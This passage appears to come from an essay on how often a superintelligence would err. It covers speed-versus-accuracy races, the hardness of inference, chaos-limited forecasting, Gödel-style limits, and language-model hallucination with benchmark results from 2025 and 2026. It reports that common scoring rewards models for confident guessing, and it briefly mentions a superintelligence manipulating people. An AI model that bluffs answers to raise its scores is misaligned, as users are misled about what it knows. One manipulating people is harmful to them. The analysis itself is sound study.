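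Deadlines set by rivals are different because they shorten as the rivals get faster. In financial markets, trades that took seconds around 2000 took milliseconds by 2010, and Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped because trading programs misread the tweet as news. A person could have seen within a minute that it described a past war, but a program that took that long to check would always have traded on real news later than its rivals.

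Competition can sustain such mistakes only while the losses from them are smaller than the gains from acting first. Suppose that the first machine to trade on a real news item earns $100, a trade on a false item loses $1,000, and checking an item takes long enough for a rival to trade first. If one item in a hundred is false, a machine that never checks earns an average of $89 per item, and a machine that checks earns nothing. If one item in ten is false, the machine that never checks loses an average of $10 per item, so it will either start checking or go out of business. The break-even point is one false item in eleven, or about 9%. It depends only on the gains and losses, so it would be the same for human and superintelligent traders. A machine that could check an item in less time than its rivals needed to read it could still trade first, but only until they caught up.

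Some of these trades don't involve a false belief. Sandberg points out that once prices start to move, it can be irrational to act only on what is true. A program that knows the tweet is about 1973 may still buy oil because it expects others to buy.

A faster chip also doesn't make information arrive sooner. Sandberg expects fast machines to spend much of their time waiting for information from sensors and cables, and suggests that the real limit on how soon they can decide is how much uncertainty they can accept. If competition shortened the deadline while evidence kept arriving at the same rate, T would fall and R would stay the same, so machines could be wrong more often than the slower people they replaced.

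Trading accuracy for speed is most likely where only the first to act gains anything, mistakes do little harm or harm someone else, and nobody can undo the result in time to still win. Sandberg cites a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which the pressure to win leads them to neglect safety. Hospitals face much less of this pressure. No rival gains by reading a patient's scan a millisecond sooner, so a machine that reads it in a second can spend the next ten minutes checking for mistakes.

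## What more computing time buys in prediction

If a weather service replaced its computer with one a thousand times faster, it might forecast only a few days further ahead. Faster computing helps when the service has good data and needs time to work out what follows from them, but it helps much less when small errors in the data grow until they ruin the forecast.

### The cost of exact answers

Suppose a safe has 40 switches and opens only when they satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 7 is down, or switch 12 is up". Someone set each switch by tossing a coin, and the safe opened. You know the conditions but can't see the switches. How likely is it that switch 1 is up?

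If switch 1 is up in every setting that works, the evidence settles its position, but you still have to find those settings. Forty switches have 2⁴⁰ settings, or about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need 18 minutes to check them all. With 80 switches it would need 38 million years.

The safe is a Bayesian network, a map of which uncertain things directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Here the switches influence the conditions, and the conditions influence the door. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is "NP-hard" (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). This means that a method that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult puzzles, including the safe. Most computer scientists believe that no such method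 exists, though nobody has proved it.

A rough answer is no easier to guarantee, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993. The safe illustrates why. If a fast method always got the probability right to within 49 percentage points, you could use it to find a setting that works. You would start by asking how likely it is that switch 1 is up. If the method gives 50% or more, the true probability is above zero, so some working setting has switch 1 up, and you fix it there. If it gives less than 50%, some working setting has switch 1 down, so you fix it down. You then do the same for each remaining switch, given the ones already fixed. After 40 questions you have a complete working setting, so the rough method has solved the hard puzzle.

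When the computing time doubles with each added switch, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would handle about 13 more switches than the person.

A better method can help more than a faster machine. If each condition mentions three switches, the best methods with a proven guarantee multiply the work by only about 1.31 for each added switch. Ignoring smaller factors, 80 switches take a few billion steps instead of a trillion trillion. A superintelligence might find even better methods, but most computer scientists believe that no method will be fast on every safe.

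### Answers that improve with time

Few people need the exact probability that a cargo ship will be late, but a shipping company could estimate it by simulating the voyage many times, with random storms and breakdowns, and counting the late arrivals. If the true chance is about 50%, the estimate will typically be off by 5 percentage points after 100 simulated voyages, half a point after 10,000, and a twentieth of a point after a million.

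This is an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever you interrupt it and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. You can then use a stopping rule like those in the previous section to decide when further improvement is no longer worth the wait. Each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as much computing, but the computing needed doesn't double with every new thing that might go wrong on the voyage.

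Simulating random settings is unlikely to help with the safe. If only one of the 2⁴⁰ settings opens it, a million random settings have about a one in a million chance of including that one. Otherwise, the safe stays shut in every simulation and you learn nothing about switch 1.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that approximation is fast when no probability in the network's tables is extreme. Their result depends on how much the probability of each thing varies with whatever directly influences it. If 30% of people with a cold have a cough and 5% of other people do, the ratio is 6, which is low enough for approximation to be fast. The safe's door either certainly opens or certainly doesn't, so the ratio is infinite and the proof doesn't apply, a problem Huggins describes as "determinism being the enemy".

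Computing time also depends on the shape of the network. Suppose a rumour passes along a line of 1,000 people, each of whom may garble it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, but you can find the chance that the last person hears it correctly by working along the line one person at a time. *Treewidth* measures roughly how far a network is from a simple branching shape like this one. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes treewidth as a determining factor in the running time of every exact method developed since 1988, and cites evidence that this is unavoidable.

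The hardness results describe the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Diagnosis is one of them, because a doctor's evidence mostly involves moderate probabilities. Codes are closer to the worst case, because people design them to be hard to break. A superintelligence might fail to break a good code, as we would, but that is no reason to think it would make as many mistakes as we do in diagnosing patients.

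### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s, one with unlimited computing time. It gives every computer program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in digits, so shorter programs count for more. It discards any program whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, then predicts the next digit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

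Suppose a program 1,000 digits long produces the sequence. The weights initially add up to at most 1. Each wrong prediction rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 2⁻ⁿ is left after n mistakes. But the program that produces the sequence is never ruled out, so its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ always remains. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however many digits it predicts.

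A similar result holds when the sequence is partly random. The predictor's error on each digit is the difference between the probability it assigns and the true one. If we square these errors and add them up over an endless sequence, the expected total is at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. For a 1,000-digit program, the expected total is at most 347, so we should expect the predictor to be off by 10 percentage points or more at most 34,700 times in the whole sequence.

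Even this ideal mind makes mistakes, but nearly all of its later predictions are as good as anyone could make. If a superintelligence resembled this mind, its error rate on a long task would fall towards the lowest possible rate.

No machine can be this predictor, because it would have to know which programs will never produce another digit, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. A real predictor can only approximate it, for example by trying all programs up to some length and running each for a limited time. Each extra digit of length doubles the number of programs, so here too a machine a thousand times faster can only try programs about ten digits longer. If the true program is longer than the machine can try, the limit of 1,000 mistakes no longer applies, and the machine might go on making mistakes indefinitely. In practice machines have to learn which possibilities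 to try, as people do, and the guarantee doesn't cover how well they will do that.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Solomonoff's predictor sees every digit of the past exactly. A weather service has thermometers that are slightly wrong, with long gaps between them. In a chaotic system such small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is d, then after a time t it is roughly

d × exp(Lt)

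where L is the rate of growth. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of at most D therefore has a prediction horizon of about

T = (1/L) ln(D/d)

Suppose errors double every two days, so that L is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 °C and can tolerate an error of 5 °C has a horizon of about 11.3 days. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of her measurements adds about 6.6 days, so the first extends her horizon to 17.9 days, and a millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days.

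Heninger and Johnson's main argument for a ceiling on what a superintelligence could do is that chaos limits prediction. After about ten days, they write, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. Better instruments would extend that limit a little, but heat and quantum effects make the positions of atoms uncertain, and chaos can amplify even that uncertainty until it is large enough to matter. They grant that a forecaster can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it will rain, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in the chaos that we have missed.

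Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate us. A commenter on their essay replied that ordinary people are already very good at manipulating each other. A con artist, for example, can manipulate a victim without predicting the victim's thoughts days ahead.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that beyond a certain time ahead, "further computational power doesn't help you", because uncertainty dominates. Forecasters work with simplified models of the world, and the errors from simplifying add to the errors in the data. Lawrence compares intelligence to precision in machining, which can never be infinite. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes his argument at length.

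Computing speed doesn't appear in the formula for T, which supports his argument. But a better forecaster can reduce d without new instruments, for example by noticing that one thermometer always reads high or by working out conditions over an ocean from readings on its coasts. She can also make the model more accurate. All of this takes thought and computing, though each tenfold reduction in d still adds only the same few days to the forecast.

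Ganguly (2025) claims in *Dual Computational Horizons* that a machine can't in general calculate its own prediction horizon. His argument combines chaos with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of reasoning capable of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. To calculate its horizon, the machine would have to prove that its forecasts stay within the tolerated error from every possible starting point, and he argues that some statements of this form are true but the machine can't prove them.

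Ganguly's proof is only a sketch, and even if it is right, it rules out only a method that finds the prediction horizon in every environment. A weather service doesn't need such a general method, because it can find its own horizon by comparing last year's forecasts with last year's weather. He also suggests that the same limit may cause the errors that language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning, but he offers this as an illustration and doesn't test it.

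### How close people are to the limits

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that this doesn't show humans are near them. Similarly, no one can run 100 metres in one second, but we can't infer from this that a particular person is a fast runner.

His best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock had earlier found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible, and asked how anyone could have foreseen the course of the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

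But when Tetlock asked about events months away, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union, some people did much better than others. Tetlock scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. The best, whom he called superforecasters, scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. This is like giving a 65% probability to whatever happened, instead of 57%. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

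So most people in the tournament were well short of the limit. The superforecasters' score improved to 0.07 in the second year, but the questions were different, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to skill. The results don't show that anyone, human or machine, could forecast politics decades ahead.

The commenter who objected that Heninger and Johnson had conflated omniscience with headroom gave a more extreme example. Even a machine that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each working at a hundred times human speed, could not forecast the weather a year ahead.

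Other commenters pointed out that a mind doesn't have to predict everything it deals with. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, and so rarely needs to know where it would go after a dozen bounces. Similarly, people build roofs that keep out rain whether or not anyone predicted it. In poker, as Kahneman and Klein noted, nobody knows the next card, but good players still make better bets. A superintelligence could avoid many wrong decisions by choosing plans that don't depend on forecasts it can't make.

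One commenter went further and argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a huge effect. Another objected that a chaotic system soon drifts off course without continued steering, and that other people or machines can counteract the steering.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others. Errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and Charney and his colleagues extrapolated the limit from that rate.

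In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurement might extend weather forecasts only up to a limit, because errors in small, fast motions grow more quickly than errors in large, slow ones. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from a storm to a continent, four days to reach the storm from a much smaller patch of air, two days to reach that patch from a still smaller one, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … days, which never reaches 16 however small the first error is. This is more restrictive than the formula for T, in which every tenfold improvement adds the same number of days.

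Lorenz's model left out important processes, and later estimates of how far ahead weather can be forecast are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite 2019 research that found errors a tenth as large as today's would allow useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. In other experiments, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts can preserve some skill to about 23 days.

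Machine learning has already overturned one supposed limit on prediction. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past data alone, without the equations of physics, would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models train on about 40 years, yet they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and use far less computing, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The old estimate applied to forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. Treating one method's limit as a limit on all forecasting is the kind of mistake Sotala warns against.

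Vonich and Hakim then challenged the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting data slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the data to fit up to 32 days of weather. These forecasts still had some skill after 33 days and met the usual standard for a useful forecast for 27.5 days.

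No forecaster could have used this method at the time, because it requires knowing what the weather turned out to be. The adjustments might also compensate for GraphCast's faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced Pangu-Weather's error four days ahead by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and they made some forecasts worse. So part of the improvement seems to come from correcting the starting data, but much of it is specific to GraphCast.

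Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained AI models to infer past weather from present weather, which worked for up to 6.5 days. That should be practically impossible, because small errors explode when the equations of the atmosphere are run backwards. The models had apparently learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Their training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the rapid growth of error.

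This smoothness makes forecasts better. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for a version that moves forward one hour at a time, though the one-hour version's errors grew more like those in physics-based models. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, but that may not fully explain the difference. In a much simpler mathematical system, shorter steps made little difference to how the models behaved when the small motions were missing from the data.

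If GraphCast's simulated atmosphere is smoother than the real one, it is easier to find a starting point in it that leads to weather you already know. Finding one wouldn't prove that anyone could have predicted that weather. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere for weeks, which is hard to explain if the atmosphere isn't predictable for that long. They suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. But they had millions of numbers to adjust, so I would not conclude that forecasts can go past the limit until someone makes such a forecast in advance.

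Even if they are right, the new limit for forecasting day-to-day weather would be about a month. A superintelligence might forecast two or three times as far ahead as we do, which would be very valuable, but it still couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular day several months away.

### Uncertain forecasts and false beliefs

Suppose it rains on three days in ten in some town, and someone asks a good forecaster whether it will rain there on a particular day six months from now. She says the chance is 30%, which is well calibrated. She knows nothing specific about that day, but she has no false belief about it.

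Beyond her horizon, a forecaster knows only that it rains on 30% of days. If she must answer yes or no, she will always say no and be wrong 30% of the time. A superintelligence forecasting beyond its own horizon would be wrong just as often. Machines must therefore err as often as people when a forecast is beyond both their horizons, as they must when guessing coin tosses. But a machine with a longer horizon can make fewer mistakes on forecasts that are within its horizon and beyond the person's. At 15 days, a person with an 11-day horizon could still only give a 30% chance of rain, while a machine with an 18-day horizon could often say whether it would rain.

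Running out of computing time doesn't have to produce false beliefs either. If you can't work out which switch settings open the safe, you can say that switch 1 has a 50% chance of being up. Over many such safes, it would be up about half the time, as you predicted, even though a faster reasoner might have been certain of its position.

A forecaster can form false beliefs when it doesn't know how far ahead it can predict. Weather services often run a model 100 times from slightly different starting points, and if it rains in 30 of the runs, they report a 30% chance of rain. If small differences grow more slowly in the model than in the real atmosphere, all 100 runs might agree on rain, and the service would report near certainty about something it can't know.

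*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models designed to give probabilities and found that they were poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open what this means for forecasts several weeks ahead, which must be well calibrated to be useful.

Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the long-run averages also change unpredictably, so a forecaster who uses an average such as "three days in ten" may be relying on a figure that is no longer true.

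A weather service can catch both mistakes because it can compare hundreds of forecasts a year with what happened. Sotala cites research suggesting that this quick feedback is one reason weather forecasters become good at their jobs. Intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether they were right, tend not to become good at theirs.

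## Answering every question against never being wrong

How often a superintelligence was wrong would depend partly on how readily it said "I don't know". Any mind can avoid false claims by declining to answer, but some of the answers it withholds would have been right.

### Turing's reply to the objection from Gödel

Gödel's theorem says that any consistent set of rules leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. Some people took this as proof that machines could never think as well as mathematicians, because mathematicians can study a machine's rules from outside and find ways to prove what the machine can't.

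In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing accepted that any machine doing mathematics would sometimes fail to give an answer when a mathematician could. But he said that the machine, unless it breaks down, is right whenever it does answer, while the mathematician is sometimes wrong. He thought the mathematician's mistakes were "an unavoidable corollary of his power of sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method".

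The objection therefore depends on a stricter standard for the machine than for the mathematician. Turing made the same point in 1947 when he said that an infallible machine could not be intelligent, a remark quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. In 1951 he predicted machines that would sometimes make mistakes and sometimes make new and interesting statements. He also described the opposite extreme from an infallible machine, one that produces every possible statement. It would eventually state every truth, but about half its statements would be false, so nobody could learn anything from it.

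As evidence that mistakes and new methods go together, Turing said that the most reliable people rarely find new methods. He called this well known and gave no data. But in the study of uses for bricks and boxes described earlier, people with more creative ideas were no less accurate on word puzzles. A mathematician can try ten wrong proofs in private before publishing one that works, so a mind that needs to make mistakes while exploring doesn't have to believe them afterwards.

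The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that no machine could match the human mind, because people can see that Gödel's unprovable statements are true. The main reply, which Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's statement about a set of rules is true only if the rules are consistent, so to see that it is true, a person must first know that they are consistent. Even experts can be wrong about this. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, had already denied that Gödel's limits prove humans superior to machines.

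### A program that does the opposite

Panigrahy and Sharan prove something narrower than Lucas and Penrose claimed. They consider systems that can answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It answers every question correctly or abstains.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
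- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Suppose a system A reports whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program then runs forever if A outputs "finishes" and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

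1. If A answers "finishes", the program runs forever and A has made a false claim. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since A never answers "finishes", the program always stops at once.
3. "Doesn't finish" would then be false too, so A has to answer "don't know".
4. People who trust A assume that it is accurate. They can follow the same steps and prove that the program finishes, which A can't report.

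This version assumes that A always reaches an answer and always gives the same one. The full proof also covers systems that run forever or answer at random. In that proof, our program receives a program's code and a written record of A examining it. If the record ends in approval, our program runs the approved program and puts "Not" in front of its output. If A could approve our program, there would be a record of the approval, and someone could give our program its own code and that record. It would then have to print "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

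A developer could build a new system that gives the right answer about this program, but someone could then write a program that calls the new system instead.

More computing time helps A in one version of the problem, where the program stops as soon as A answers that the program won't stop within a trillion steps. If A gives that answer early, the program stops early and A is wrong. To be accurate, A must use almost all of the trillion steps before answering, or else abstain. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within that limit.

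Humans have blind spots of the same kind. A friend who is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" can avoid a false answer only by keeping quiet. If she says no, she has answered "no", so the right answer was yes. If she says yes, she hasn't answered "no", so she is wrong. A bystander who trusts her never to answer falsely can predict that she won't say no. A second machine could make the same kind of prediction about A. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall.

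They also extend the result to systems that only have to be roughly calibrated. Suppose A expresses doubt by varying its answers, and says "halts" on 80% of its attempts at a certain program. A counts as calibrated if the program's true chance of halting is within 25 percentage points of that figure, which here means at least 55%. A may also abstain on every attempt. They prove that for any calibrated system that always gives a response, counting abstention as a response, there is a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability but on which the system always abstains. The proof uses a program that runs A repeatedly to estimate how often it gives a certain answer.

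In each case, the hard problem is designed to defeat one particular system. A could correctly check every program anyone ever wanted to run and still fail on the one designed to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan grant that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they suggest that programs that refer to an AI system may become less far-fetched as these systems become more general.

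The theorem doesn't establish how often a superintelligence would err. The accurate system in the theorem never errs, but to achieve this it must sometimes give no answer. The theorem also doesn't rule out a superintelligence that is both accurate and trusted, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require a superintelligence to solve every problem that a person can.

### Why language models make things up

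A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model was probably guessing, since its answer kept changing.

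Developers first train a language model to imitate a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining tends to produce false statements even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof rests on the idea that a model can't reliably produce true statements unless it can tell them from false ones.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. To turn a language model into a judge, count a statement as accepted if the model has more than a 1/|E| chance of writing it, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

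err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of possible valid statements. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements it would accept and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

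Misjudgements lead to false statements. Suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text. If δ is zero, then 30% of what the model writes must also be statements it would reject. It has at most a 1/|E| chance of writing each of these, so if there are far fewer true statements than false ones, the true ones can account for very little of the 30%, and nearly all of it must be false. Accepting false statements adds to the model's false output, because it has more than a 1/|E| chance of writing each statement it accepts.

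When a model answers questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question. A question about a birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 20% of the test statements and δ is zero, at least 39% of its answers about birthdays will be false.

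### Facts that appear only once

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so it needs to have seen the date in training. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often the date will be missing from the training data, using a method that Turing devised and Good published in 1953. For example, if a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in her net, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught is about 20%.

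Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, a model trained on a billion examples has an error rate of at least 19%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the correction for chance is larger. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method could get the rate down to about 20%, so no one could prove a much higher minimum.

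This result applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A more capable model can avoid other kinds of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

A superintelligence might be no better than we are at deducing a stranger's birthday without evidence, but it wouldn't have to make one up. Kalai and colleagues point out that someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of known answers and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower limits on error rates apply to models that closely imitate their training text. This system wouldn't, so it would have a large δ and could have an error rate of zero.

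But a system like that can't say much that is new. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is close to Turing's choice between a reliable machine and one that finds new methods, though it concerns a mathematical model of language learning rather than intelligence in general.

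### How scoring rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it says "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give some, but possibly less than for an answer containing a hallucination.

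Searching the web doesn't remove this incentive, because a model that searches and finds nothing can still improve its score by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

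This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The table shows what a model that is 80% confident should do.

| Confidence required (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

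(Kalai and colleagues give the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

Some exams for humans have used the same idea. The American SAT once deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That corresponds to a t of 0.2, so a student gained nothing on average from a random guess.

If a well-calibrated model follows this rule with t at 0.9, fewer than 10% of its answers will be wrong in the long run, however little it knows. The same is true of a well-calibrated schoolchild. A superintelligence could answer far more questions than the child, but the share of its answers that were wrong needn't be much lower. It could lower that share by raising t, though it would then answer fewer questions.

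### False answers and refusals in 2025 and 2026

More capable models have sometimes made more false claims. In April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for o3 and o4-mini. On questions about public figures, o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. According to OpenAI, o3 made more claims overall, so it made more true ones and more false ones.

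Later that year OpenAI compared o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5 on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer model 22%, so o4-mini would rank higher if only right answers counted. But it got 75% wrong and declined only 1%, while the newer model got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

Companies choose which results to publish about their own models, so an independent test is useful. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs it, reports three figures for each model:

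- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.
- The index gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100.

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a hallucination rate of 91% for that Google model. This means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time, not that 91% of all its answers were false.

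At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an index of only 4.8. The leading models have improved a lot since then, and the table shows results from 2026. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of questions that a model got wrong, to within about one percentage point. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

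| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
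| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

The April 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* put GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third on the index, because it answered almost every question whether or not it knew the answer. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, got about half as many questions wrong. If Astra had kept GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86%, its greater knowledge alone would have reduced wrong answers from 37% of questions to 32%. The rest of the improvement, from 32% to 19%, came from answering wrongly less often when it didn't know the answer.

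A new model can know more than its predecessor without clearly making fewer false claims. Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 65% and an index of 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in August, and 67% and 43 for Fable 5.1 in September. The newer model therefore knew slightly more but, allowing for rounding, got at least as many questions wrong.

Gemini 4 Argon gave fewer right answers than GPT-6 Astra, 51% against 63%, but its hallucination rate was 15% against Astra's 51%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. The two scored almost the same on the index because Argon's fewer wrong answers roughly made up for its fewer right ones.

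In the September results, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that knows little can still avoid false claims by declining to answer. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) cites a rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2, which is about half its size. The post attributes the difference to training on large amounts of factual text, which it says teaches a model to always have an answer. Comparing two models from different companies can't establish this, because the companies may also have trained them differently on when to decline.

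So models that know more have not reliably made fewer false claims. A model that knows more has fewer questions to get wrong, but models have differed more in how often they decline to answer than in how much they know.

### How far to trust the newest figures

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the test with 3,000 questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, down from 15% on the earlier version. The rate depends on which questions a model gets, so the drop doesn't show that Argon improved. The ranking may not last long either, because TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, both released that month.

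Companies might also train models to do well on this test. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that models in general had memorised the published answers.

A model could score 54 out of 100 without making a mistake, by answering 54% of the questions correctly and declining the rest. Carbon, which scored 54, comes fairly close to this. On the figures above, about one in fourteen of its answers is wrong, compared with one in four for Fable 5.1. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took Carbon's score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts, but a model can also score low because it declines to answer.

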